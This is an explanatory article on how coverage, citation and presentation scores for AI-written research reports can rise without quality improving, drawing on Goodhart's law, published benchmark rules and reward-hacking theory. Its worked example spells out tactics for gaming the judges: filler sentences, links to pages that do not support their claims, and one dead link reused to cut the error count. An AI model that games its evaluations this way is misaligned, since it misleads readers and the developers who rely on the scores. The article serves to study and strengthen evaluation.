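# Gaming the scores of long AI-written reports: how coverage, citation and presentation metrics can rise while quality does not

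## Long-form reports, the scores they receive, and Goodhart's law

A long-form report answers an open question in many paragraphs, usually with cited sources, and has no single correct text. AI research agents now produce such reports on request by searching for sources, reading them and writing up the findings with references. Companies often sell this service as "deep research". Developers and academics compare the agents by scoring their reports, and most of the scores count how many expected points a report covers, how many of its claims cite a source, or how many formatting rules it follows. Metric gaming means raising such a count without making the report truer, deeper or more useful.

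### Why graders count

Unlike a sum, a report assessing the legal position of TikTok in the United States cannot be checked against an answer key. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *DREAM* that two experts given the same question will write different reports that may be equally good. Similarity to either one is therefore a poor measure of a new report's quality.

Early work on long answers used ROUGE, which measures word overlap between a model's answer and one written by a person. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reports that ROUGE could not separate valid answers from invalid ones on a set of questions from Reddit, where a question like "What causes traffic?" has many plausible answers. Trivial baselines scored almost as well as strong answers. Research agents are a further difficulty because many of the 100 tasks in *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming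 and colleagues, 2025) need current information, so the right content changes with the date.

Human experts can compare reports, but they are slow and often disagree. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five people with graduate degrees to rank reports on computer science questions, three at a time. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes, too long to grade thousands of reports this way. When two experts judged the same pair of reports, they agreed 55% of the time. That figure is somewhat harsh, because it counts a tie against a preference as disagreement (a more lenient rule raises it to 82.9%) and because several of the systems were close in quality.

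So graders turned to LLM judges, language models that grade text written by another system. When Wang and colleagues tried the obvious method, asking the judge for one mark out of ten, its agreement with people was below 60%. A judge that began with a favourable overall verdict rarely went on to check for errors. Agreement was much higher on narrow questions, and on a list of ten yes/no items about presentation, the judges matched human graders in 98.3% of cases. People also need to write a checklist only once, and a judge can then apply it to any number of reports. Wang and colleagues report more than 1,500 hours of human labour on their tasks and checklists.

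Judges and people agree on whether a report meets an item, but that agreement doesn't show whether a report that meets all the items is good.

### What the scores measure

A coverage score is the share of expected content that the judge finds in the report. The expected content is a checklist (also called a rubric) of criteria for one question, or a set of nuggets, which are single key facts that a good answer should contain. For example, Wang and colleagues use nine checklist items for a question about the size of the US market for enterprise AI services, and one item is whether the report gives the market size for 2024 and 2025. Developers grade their own products the same way. In *Thomson* (2026), a model developer's technical report, the judge receives the full text being graded and one item at a time, and marks the item as addressed, partly addressed, not addressed or contradicted.

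Many checklists carry weights. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for this kind of grading, gives the formula that a benchmark called ResearcherBench uses (a benchmark being a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule):

coverage = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the report meets criterion i and 0 if it does not, and the weight wᵢ ranges from 1 for a nice-to-have to 3 for a core finding. Because the score is additive, a report can make up for missing one core finding by including three nice-to-haves.

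Coverage measures how much a report leaves out, and *DRBench Pro* (2026) treats it as complementary to scores that assess what the report includes. Factual precision, for example, is the share of a report's separate claims that are found to be true when checked. A report with 50 claims, 45 of them true, has a factual precision of 90%, regardless of how many sources it cites. A two-sentence report can have perfect precision and almost no coverage.

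Two scores deal with citations. Citation association measures whether each factual claim has a source attached, regardless of what the source contains. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sentence that puts medium-lift launch vehicles at 56.63% of the market in 2024, which passes only if it has a link. Citation support measures whether the attached source backs the claim, so the same sentence passes only if the linked page confirms the 56.63% figure. The names vary between benchmarks. Wang and colleagues call support "citation accuracy", and Ben Avraham and colleagues call it "citation faithfulness". Hwang and colleagues split it into citation recall (the share of claims that their sources fully support) and citation precision (the share of citations that support their claims at least in part).

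A presentation score covers structure, grammar, formatting and orderly references. A typical item is whether every entry in the reference list is cited in the text. Wang and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore accuracy when grading presentation.

Much of the trouble in this field comes from confusing whether a claim has a source, whether the source supports it, and whether it is true. The link for the 56.63% figure, for example, might lead to a page about rockets that never mentions market shares, in which case the claim has a source but no support. If the link leads to a blog post that prints the figure, the claim is supported, but it is still false if the blogger copied the number wrongly. A true claim may also have no citation at all. Ben Avraham and colleagues call the mistake of inferring that a supported claim is true the "Citation-Alignment Fallacy", and show that a benchmark's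 citation score can stay flat while well-cited falsehoods replace the facts in a text.

None of these scores establishes whether a report's argument is valid. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which derives checklists from expert reports, excludes argument validity from its completeness measure because the generic rules for judging validity need further validation.

Evidence from Hwang and colleagues suggests that the counts track what experts want only loosely. Over 600 pairs of reports, the coverage score agreed with experts' overall preference 47.3% of the time, and an average of four scores agreed 51.6% of the time, not far below the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. In a smaller test of 60 pairs, the coverage score matched the experts' overall preference in only 25% of pairs but matched their ratings of coverage in 58.3%. The judge was measuring coverage tolerably well, but coverage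 was not what decided the experts' preferences. Five experts in one field are too few to establish exact percentages, but the gap is large, and it existed before anyone had tuned a system to the score.

### Goodhart's law

All these scores are proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of what they care about. The standard warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to target the measure of the money supply that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property bust were partly responsible, but the breakdown was most extreme for the measures that the banks had targeted.

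At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018) is an unsigned first-person account on a central-banking blog, apparently by Goodhart himself. It calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

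The familiar wording of Goodhart's law appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, which discusses the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* traces that version to Keith Hoskin, who wrote a year earlier.

Goodhart's "tend to" is probably a better guide than Strathern's more quotable sentence, because a score that becomes a target can remain informative for a while, or about some things. How far a given score for long reports diverges from quality, and under how much pressure, is an empirical question.

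### Gaming, weakness and improvement

The word "gaming", which does not appear in Goodhart's original formulation, became current in economics and public administration in the early 2000s, according to Hood and Piotrowska. It meant tactical behaviour, either getting round rules or exploiting vague categories, for some benefit. Their classic example is a Soviet cartoon from the 1950s, perhaps apocryphal, of a nail factory that meets its annual target with a single gigantic nail because the planners had set the target in tons. They class this as gaming rather than fabrication because the nail is real and no rule forbids it.

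The tactical sense of metric gaming is too narrow for AI systems, because a score can drift away from quality even when nobody is trying to game it. Suppose a team builds a hundred versions of a research agent and keeps the one with the highest score. That version is probably better than average, but it has probably also been luckier with the judge. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) explains that selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the wider sense, metric gaming therefore covers any rise in a proxy without a rise in what it stands for, whether intended or not. The distinction between gaming and fabrication also matters less here, because a link to a nonexistent page adds as much to a count of attached sources as a real link does.

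Gaming is easy to confuse with real improvement because both raise the score. Suppose an agent's citation association climbs from 60% to 90% after an update. The agent may now look for a source before making a claim and drop the claim if it finds none, which gives readers a better report. Or it may write exactly as before and then attach the nearest search result to every sentence. In that case readers gain nothing, and some will trust the text more than they should. Only the second update is gaming, but the score alone doesn't show which one happened. Mixtures are also likely, where only part of the gain reflects a better report.

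A score can also miss a weakness that no one is exploiting. Ben Avraham and colleagues generated reports on 20 fast-moving topics, once with information from December 2025 and once as if the writer's knowledge had ended in January of that year. An existing benchmark gave the current reports 50.02 for comprehensiveness and the outdated ones 50.04. The benchmark missed a serious fault, but this was not gaming, because no one had tuned the reports to the score and the score had not risen. Gaming could start there, though, since an agent that stopped looking for recent news to save effort would not lose any points for comprehensiveness.

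A bad report with a high score is therefore weak evidence of gaming. To show gaming, a researcher needs to measure how both the score and the quality changed, and to measure quality separately from the score, for example with a fact-check, a panel of readers, or a stronger judge. These measures are also proxies for quality, though usually better ones.

### When the score becomes the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward. The model writes several reports on the same question, a judge scores each one, and the training algorithm makes reports like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model shifts towards whatever the judge scores highly, and a report's quality affects training only to the extent that it affects the score.

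Reward hacking is metric gaming by a model in training, when the proxy is its reward. Researchers can detect it by scoring the model's outputs with two judges. The training judge's scores are used to train the model, while the reference judge is stronger and is not used in training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the reference judge's scores stall or fall, the model has probably learned to score well with the training judge rather than to do the task.

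Training requires more accurate scores than ranking products does, because it rewards single reports. When Hwang and colleagues averaged scores over many reports, the resulting ranking of systems had a correlation of 0.40 with the experts' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For single reports, the correlation was 0.25. The choice of judge also matters. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models, which developers train to stand in for human preference, on 160 pairs of reports of similar length. The best conventional reward model, which outputs only a number, picked the better report in 68% of pairs, while the best general-purpose language model did so in 92%. The test used checklists from earlier benchmarks to decide which report was better, and people removed the clearest mistakes. Accuracy on this test therefore measures how well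 a judge reproduces checklist verdicts, which is a slightly different skill from recognising a good report.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of research address whether this happens to long reports, and each answers a different question. Mathematical theory can show when a higher score will go with a worse text, under assumptions that real reports may not meet. Experiments that alter a text and score it again can show which edits change the score without improving the report. Systems built by developers who know the test indicate how many points someone can gain by aiming for them. Training experiments test whether a model finds the same weaknesses unaided when the score is its reward. Preference studies test whether human readers respond to surface signs such as the number of citations, which matters because human ratings are the usual check on LLM judges. Audits of deployed systems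 measure how often the reports people receive contain unsupported or false claims, though they seldom reveal why. Trials of redesigned scores test whether a different rule fixes a weakness and whether it creates a new one.

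## What the scoring rules leave open: one report worked through

Benchmark developers usually publish their scoring rules, often with the full instructions to the judge. Anyone can therefore search the rules for easy points, as a writer interested only in the score would. This shows which gains the rules permit, but not whether any system makes them, and a judge may be stricter or more lenient than its instructions.

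Two benchmarks have enough published detail for this exercise. Wang and colleagues score LiveResearchBench reports with DeepEval, a suite of six metrics. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores report quality with RACE and citations with FACT.

### Two drafts

Suppose an agent writes a short market report, and the benchmark has nine checklist questions for the task. Draft A answers seven of the nine questions, so its coverage is 78%. It has ten sentences with one factual claim each, and eight of the claims are true, so its factual precision is 80%. Six of the ten claims (60%) carry a link, and five of those six links (83%) support their claim.

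A writer who cares only about the scores now links each of the four bare claims to a page that is on the right topic but does not contain the claim. The writer also adds 20 obvious, true and properly linked sentences, for instance that many large companies now use AI. Two of these sentences answer the missing checklist questions. The resulting draft B has 30 claims, 28 of them true. Coverage is now 100%, precision is 93%, and every claim has a link. Support is still 83%.

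Draft B is three times as long as draft A and still contains both false claims. Four of its links don't help a reader who follows them. It answers two questions that draft A missed, so part of the gain in coverage is real, but it also adds 18 sentences of filler.

The support figure is unchanged because two effects cancel out. The four useless links alone would have cut it to 5 out of 10, or 50%, but the 20 easy links raise it back to 25 out of 30, or 83%. The effects cancel exactly only because the numbers are invented, but any large supply of easy links will mask some bad ones.

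### DeepEval, metric by metric

For coverage, the judge gives each checklist question one point or none, and must give none if any part of the answer is missing, incomplete or incorrect. A plan for finding a figure gets no point, and neither does an admission that the figure is unavailable. These rules are a sensible defence against bluffing. They also mean that draft B's two useful sentences get points only if they answer their questions in full.

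Each checklist item is worth one point, but the work needed to answer it fully depends on its wording. Wang and colleagues' project page shows the checklist for a task on the US electric vehicle market. One item asks whether the report identifies key challenges "such as supply chain and cost pressures", and a single sentence naming both might be enough. Another requires a comparison of four car makers or models across several regions on market share, production capacity and pricing. Even with only two regions, that takes 24 findings. A writer can also look the items up, because Wang and colleagues released a dataset of 80 questions with all 543 of their checklist items.

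The judge can only partly enforce the rule against incorrect answers, because it receives the question, the checklist and the report, but no source to check the answers against. It may catch a figure that contradicts the rest of the report or its training data. A plausible but wrong market size for the current year has a good chance of passing.

The citation association score starts at 100 and falls with the number of uncited claims, to 90 for one or two, 80 for three or four, and so on down to 10 for 18 or more. Draft A scores 80 and draft B scores 100. Because the score depends on the number of uncited claims and not their share, padding alone doesn't raise it. Draft A with the 20 extra sentences but without the useless links would still score 80, though the share of claims with a link would rise from 60% to 87%. Deleting the four uncited claims would also raise the score to 100, but might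 lower coverage.

The judge also flags links that clearly do not match their claim. But it reads only the report and does not open the linked pages, so a useless link can pass if it looks right. To test this metric, Wang and colleagues had people review 128 problems that the judges had flagged, and the people agreed with 85.9% of them. Because the sample contained only flagged problems, it cannot be used to estimate how many bad links the judges missed, and those are the links a writer trying to game the score would rely on.

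The presentation score comes from ten yes/no questions, the same for every task. Six of them concern citation bookkeeping:

- whether every entry in the reference list has a citation in the text
- whether every citation in the text has an entry in the list
- whether there is exactly one reference list, in a consistent order
- whether the citation style is the same throughout
- whether citations stand at the end of a clause or sentence
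- whether the numbering has no gaps or duplicates

The other four cover structure, grammar and spelling, tables and figures, and formatting. Tidy references help a reader check something, but a short program can enforce most of these rules. Wang and colleagues built such a check into one of their agents. A link with the right number scores the same on these six questions whether or not it is useful.

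A report without tables or figures automatically passes the table question, so leaving out a comparison table that readers would want is safer than including one with an empty cell. The numbering question likewise applies only to reports that number their citations.

Padding can lower the presentation score. One spelling mistake fails the grammar question, and a mistake is more likely in 30 sentences than in ten. A judge might also decide that draft B is unfocused. Either failure would take off 10 points.

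For factual and logical consistency, the judge counts contradictions within the report and applies the same scale of deductions. Its instructions exclude factual accuracy. The two false claims therefore lose the report no points unless they contradict another sentence, and obvious truths about the market are unlikely to contradict them. None of the six metrics, including citation accuracy, directly tests whether a claim is true.

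To measure citation accuracy, a judge with web access opens the links and counts three kinds of error: dead links, pages on an irrelevant topic, and claims that the page does not support. Draft A has one error and draft B has five. Adding good links does not improve the score, because it is a count of errors and not a percentage. A writer can still game the count, because dead and irrelevant links count once per address, while unsupported claims count one by one. Attaching the same dead but plausible address to all four bare claims would add one error instead of four. The check is also expensive, and Wang and colleagues ran it on only three systems and two types of task.

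To score depth, the judge compares each report with one from a baseline agent, Open Deep Research, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. Both reports receive up to five points on each of five qualities: detailed reasoning, layered insight, critical evaluation, analytical use of evidence, and insight density. Draft B should lose points on insight density, which the instructions define as substantive analysis per token (a word or part of a word). Text that is mostly filler gets zero.

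Draft B may still avoid losing to the baseline. It contains every sentence of draft A, so its scores for the other four qualities need not fall. Suppose draft A totals 15 points and the baseline 14, and padding lowers draft B's density score by two points, giving it a total of 13. The judge calls any difference of one point or less a tie, so both drafts tie with the baseline, and the win rate excludes ties.

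The headline average in Wang and colleagues' main results covers presentation, consistency, coverage and citation association, but not depth or citation accuracy, the two metrics on which draft B should do worse. If both drafts have perfect presentation and consistency, draft A averages about 89 and draft B averages 100. If the association judge also flags every bad link, both drafts have five citation problems and score 70 on that metric, but draft B still averages 92.5 to draft A's 87 because its coverage is higher.

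The omission has practical reasons. Depth is a win rate against one baseline, which is hard to average with marks out of 100, and few systems have a citation accuracy result. Wang and colleagues also publish the depth results next to the average, so readers can see that the agent with the best coverage won only 6.1% of its depth comparisons. Still, a developer who wants to top the table has no reason to work on depth or citation accuracy.

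In a post introducing the benchmark, Wang and colleagues wrote that the six metrics stop models from "hacking" their outputs with shorter or safer reports. The coverage metric does penalize short reports. But padding lowers the headline average only through occasional slips in grammar, structure or consistency.

### RACE and FACT

RACE depends more on the judge's discretion. For each task, a language model sets weights for four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It then writes weighted criteria for each dimension. The judge reads the report next to a reference report on the same task and gives both a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The weighted marks add up to a total S for each report, and the final score is

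score = S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference))

A report as good as the reference therefore scores 0.5, which the leaderboard shows as 50. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges shown one report at a time tended to give everything high marks. The reference reports came from Google's Gemini Deep Research in April 2025.

Before the judge reads a report, another model strips out all links, citation marks and reference lists, because long citations can distort the scores. This removes Draft B's useless links, so only its 20 added sentences can affect its RACE score. The false claims are hard for the judge to catch because it has neither the sources nor the links to them.

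The padding's effect on the total score depends on the weights and on the judge's reaction. In one of Du and colleagues' sample tasks, the weights are 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for insight, 0.20 for instruction-following and 0.15 for readability. Suppose the extra sentences raise comprehensiveness by two marks and lower insight and readability by one mark each. The total then rises by 0.10 (0.60 gained, 0.50 lost). If insight falls by two marks instead, the total drops by 0.25. The scoring rules don't determine how the judge will react, so finding out requires tests with altered reports.

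RACE matched experts' preferences between pairs of reports in 71.3% of cases, slightly above the 68.4% rate at which the experts agreed with each other. But those reports came from four commercial agents working normally, so this agreement doesn't show whether RACE would give too much credit to a report padded to raise its score.

FACT deals only with claims that have a link. A language model extracts each statement together with its cited address, removes duplicates, fetches the page and decides whether it supports the statement. Two scores follow. Citation accuracy is the share of these pairs that pass, averaged over tasks, and a report with no citations gets zero. Effective citations is a count:

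effective citations = supported pairs across all tasks / number of tasks

FACT counts supported citations per report, with no upper limit. Draft A has 5 effective citations and draft B has 25, though both have 83% accuracy. Du and colleagues describe the count as a measure of valuable, verifiably supported information, but the judge tests only whether the information is supported. A linked sentence stating that many companies use AI adds as much to the count as one with a hard-to-find sales figure.

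Removing duplicates offers limited protection. The rule merges only statements that give exactly the same fact from the same web address, so 20 different platitudes all remain. As written, it also keeps a repeated platitude if the repeat cites a different source.

FACT ignores uncited claims, so the four bare claims in draft A do not lower its score. A writer who faced only this test would add the padding and skip the useless links, which would raise accuracy to 25 out of 26, or 96%. The useless links help only on a score like DeepEval's citation association. A writer who faces both tests can still include them, because the padding offsets the accuracy they lose under FACT.

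These rules are still in use. According to the *DeepResearch Bench* project page, the maintainers changed the judges to GPT-5.5 for RACE and GPT-5.4-mini for FACT in May 2026 but kept both citation scores. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) also uses effective citations. It lists comprehensiveness and instruction-following as its criteria from RACE and omits insight and readability, the dimensions where padding is most likely to lower the score.

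### Which measures fall

Some newer rules prevent some of these tricks. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines claim groundedness as the share of all claims, cited or not, that are supported. Draft A scores 5 out of 10, or 50%, and attaching useless links doesn't change that. Padding still raises the score, to 83% if 25 of 30 claims are supported. The paper's coverage score is easier to raise than DeepEval's because it gives half a point for a partial answer. Two sentences that merely touched on the missing questions would lift draft A from 78% to 89%.

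*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also checks some claims without a link. If an uncited sentence depends on an earlier one, the system checks it against the earlier sentence's source. This could expose a false claim that appears to be supported by a good citation nearby. The system does not check claims with no recoverable source anywhere in the report.

A more specific checklist makes filler less useful. *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026) has 9,430 yes/no items for 132 tasks, or about 71 per task, and its developers drew them from articles by experts. Obvious sentences will satisfy few of these items. But the developers have released all of them, so a writer could write sentences to match them.

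The table shows the effect of each change separately, assuming that every link has a different URL and that the useless links look relevant enough for the association judge to accept them.

| Measure | Draft A | Useless links only | Padding only | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 78% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Factual precision | 80% | 80% | 93% | 93% |
| Claims with a link | 60% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
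| Links that support their claim | 83% | 50% | 96% | 83% |
| Supported claims as a share of all claims | 50% | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| DeepEval citation association | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| DeepEval citation errors (lower is better) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| FACT effective citations | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| False claims | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Checklist answers per sentence | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Padding improves every percentage in the table, because adding easy successes lowers the share of failures. Factual precision rises by 13 points without a single correction. Padding does not improve the error counts. The number of false claims stays at two however much the writer adds, and each useless link adds a citation error. But error counts, like precision, favour short reports.

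The padding lowers only one measure, the number of checklist answers per sentence, which falls from 0.7 to 0.3. DeepEval, RACE and FACT do not include this measure, though DeepEval's insight density is similar. If it became a target, it could be gamed too, since nine bare answers in nine sentences, with no explanation or evidence, would score a perfect 1.0.

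## Theory: when a higher score goes with a worse text

Padding draft B took its writer almost no effort. Most ways of raising a score use up resources, usually time or space that could have gone into another part of the report, and much of the formal work on gaming starts from that trade-off. The rest assumes only that the judge makes mistakes.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.

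The regressional form is the luck with the judge that helps put one of a hundred versions of an agent on top. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give its size when the mark is true quality plus a random error, and the two are independent and both follow a bell curve:

expected quality = average quality + (mark − average mark) × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

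V stands for variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal and the average report has a quality and a mark of 60, a report marked 80 has an expected quality of 70, so half of its apparent advantage is luck. Noise of this kind exaggerates differences in quality, but expected quality still rises with the mark, so the report with the highest mark is still the best one to pick.

That reassurance depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers errors that follow a power law, where huge values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If the errors have a thicker tail than quality does, then among the top marks a higher mark goes with lower quality. A judge that is usually off by two or three points, but occasionally gives a confident fabrication a far higher mark than it deserves, would err somewhat like this,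 and those overmarked reports would be concentrated at the top of its ranking. Marks out of 100 can't follow a true power law, so for benchmarks the result is a warning about rare large errors and not a direct prediction.

In the extremal form, the proxy moves outside the range where anyone has checked it. Among reports of 500 to 3,000 words, longer ones may well be better because they leave out less. A team that rewards length on this evidence could end up with 30,000-word reports in which the extra text makes the answer hard to find. Manheim and Garrabrant give two possible reasons for such failures. The relationship between the proxy and quality may have been curved all along, but too slightly to notice in ordinary reports, or a different relationship may hold beyond some boundary.

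The causal form can appear without anything extreme. In ordinary reports, citations and accuracy go together because careful researchers tend to cite more sources and make fewer mistakes. Adding ten links to a finished draft raises its citation count without making the research more careful, so the relationship fails from the first added link. Choosing among unaltered drafts by citation count would still tend to select the more careful ones.

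The adversarial form involves someone whose goals differ from those of the benchmark's maintainers. The maintainers want to find the best research agent, while a vendor wants first place and can read the published checklist. Once the vendor tunes its agent to the checklist, a high score partly reflects that tuning. When the maintainers create the motive themselves, for instance by offering a prize, Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect. The name comes from a perhaps apocryphal story about colonial India, in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them.

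### Ten hours and two tasks

The economics of pay offers the standard explanation for why a quality that nobody scores should get worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that incentive pay both makes people work harder and directs their attention. When tasks compete for attention, paying for the measurable one draws effort from the rest.

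An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. A writer improving a draft can divide ten hours between covering checklist items and checking facts. Spending e hours on either task completes 20e − e² percent of it, so the first hour completes 19%, the fifth 11% and the tenth only 1%. The reader cares equally about both tasks, so quality is the average of the two percentages.

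If the score also counts both equally, the writer does best by spending five hours on each, as the reader would want. If the score counts only coverage, the writer does best by spending all ten hours on it. The score then rises from 75 to 100, while quality falls from 75 to 50. The tenth hour adds one point of coverage, but the writer could have used it to correct 19% of the errors.

| Hours on coverage | Items covered | Errors corrected | Quality |
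|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 96% | 66 |
| 5 | 75% | 75% | 75 |
| 6.7 | 89% | 56% | 72 |
| 7.5 | 94% | 44% | 69 |
| 8 | 96% | 36% | 66 |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 50 |

Giving facts a small weight in the score only partly solves the problem. If the score is additive and coverage counts three times as much as checking, the writer spends 7.5 hours on coverage, and quality is 69.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They treat a trained agent as if it maximised a mixture of its score, with share λ, and what its designer really wants, with share 1 − λ. Each quality then has a distortion index:

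D = λ × (weight in the score / true weight) + (1 − λ)

The first term is zero for any quality the score does not measure. If λ is one half and the score gives coverage its true weight, D is 1 for coverage and 0.5 for checking. The writer in the example would then spend 6.7 hours on coverage, and the text would have a quality of 72.

Wang and Huang prove that an agent puts no more effort into unscored qualities than is ideal, and usually less. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a fixable bug. That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports, because the proof compares the agent with the best possible one. An agent can fall short of that ideal and still write better reports than it did before training. The proof also assumes that effort on one quality never improves another.

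They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent uses, because each pair of tools adds new ways to go wrong. Four tools form six pairs and ten form 45, and evaluation is unlikely to keep up. This argument is less convincing for reports, because a reader who checks the finished claims will catch some bad hand-overs between the search tool and the writer without testing that pair separately.

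Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose work is worthless without attention to detail, which nobody can measure. The best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time, because any bonus would draw attention away from the details. This result assumes that people do some work without a bonus. By analogy, if a research agent already checks some facts by habit, its developer might do better to leave it alone than to train it on coverage only.

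In less drastic cases the employer can reward the measurable task, but by less than it is worth. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, their formula comes down to

best reward for coverage = value of coverage − value of checking × checking displaced

where the last term is the amount of checking lost for each extra unit of coverage. Another of their remedies is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers. A separate fact-checker with five reserved hours, for example, could not lose them to coverage.

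### Attributes that the score omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how far an attribute can fall when a proxy omits it. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes and always prefers more of each. A shared limit constrains all the attributes, and each has a minimum. A machine optimizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes until the proxy can rise no further.

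If this process settles at all, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could reduce an omitted attribute a little, use the freed room for a scored one and raise the proxy again, so the process would not have settled.

When a report has a limit of 2,000 words and a score that counts covered items, a sentence that explains a disputed figure or admits a gap in the evidence uses up words without raising the score. A writer who kept optimising for the score would eventually replace every such sentence with one that covered another item. Without a word limit, the explanation may survive, but readers' attention is limited, and few will reach it on page 40.

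Reaching the minimum is not always a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it "may not even be suboptimal". Their example is a system that recommends content to users with limited attention. It has four attributes, whose squares may add up to at most 100. A balanced system can score 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only two of them ends with about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the others, for a total of about 14. This lowers the total if the system started at 18 but raises it if the system started at 10.

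A guaranteed loss needs two more conditions. First, for any level of value, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on every attribute, along with some technical assumptions, are enough to ensure this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to do serious damage. Inaccuracy in a report on drug doses is dangerous, for example, while a market report may still be usable without caveats. In practice accuracy probably stays well above zero, because even a judge without sources will reject absurd claims.

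Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first holds the omitted attributes fixed, so the ten-hour writer could not take time away from checking. The second updates the proxy at intervals so that it always includes whatever currently matters most. For example, a developer might reward coverage until reports stop missing important findings, and then switch to accuracy.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

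Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy can never mislead. They call a proxy hackable if there are two ways of behaving, A and B, for which

proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true value(A) > true value(B)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never reduce the true value. The definition covers only cases in which the true value falls, so it excludes a model that games the metric by raising its score while its reports stay equally good.

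Their main example is a robot that cleans three rooms, and the same arithmetic applies to a checklist for a report with three findings. Suppose each finding is worth one point to the reader, and the writer either includes it or leaves it out. A checklist of two findings is unhackable, but a checklist of one is hackable, because a report with only the listed finding scores 1 and is worth 1, while a report with only the two unlisted findings scores 0 and is worth 2.

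A checklist can also score the worse report higher when it gives equal points to findings of unequal value. Suppose three findings are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the checklist gives one point for each. A report with the two lesser findings scores 2 and is worth 2.5, while a report with only the major finding scores 1 and is worth 3.

The safe checklist stops being safe when the writer behaves somewhat randomly, as language models do. Suppose each finding is worth 1, and one model includes the listed finding half the time and the unlisted finding every time. Its reports score 0.5 on average and are worth 1.5. Another model includes the listed finding 60% of the time and nothing else, so its reports average 0.6 in both score and worth. Training that turned the first model into the second would raise the score but make the reports worse.

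Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the full range of probabilistic behaviour, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two rates all behaviours equally. The same holds even among behaviours that come close to the best possible score. For a finite set of behaviours, some informative unhackable proxy always exists, but it may not be the one a benchmark uses. An organiser who ranks ten finished agents therefore has a better chance of a safe score than a developer who trains an agent on the score.

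Almost every practical score is hackable by this standard, so the label is of limited use. It applies equally to trivial and disastrous disagreements, and it ignores whether training is likely to lead from A to B. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### The over-optimisation curve

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a developer keeps optimising for a proxy. They used models from the GPT-3 family and answers to general instructions, not research reports. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the reference judge, as the true standard. They trained smaller reward models, the training judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgements. Then they raised a training judge's score, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the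 one with the highest score.

The true score first rose and then fell as they pushed the proxy further. For the best of n answers, the curve was

true score = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual output (the square root of the KL divergence). The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects the harm from pushing further. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a slightly different shape.

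Larger training judges and more preference data reduced the damage. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not improve the trade-off, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because normally distributed noise alone cannot produce it. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate the judge deliberately, and advised caution in applying the curves to more capable models.

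The quality of the ten-hour writer's report can follow a similar curve for a different reason. If the writer starts with two hours on coverage and gradually moves all ten there, quality rises from 66 to 75 and then falls to 50. This fall comes from limited time, whereas the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment came from a judge's mistakes about unfamiliar text. Both causes could operate when training on long reports, and we could not tell from the curve's shape which was responsible.

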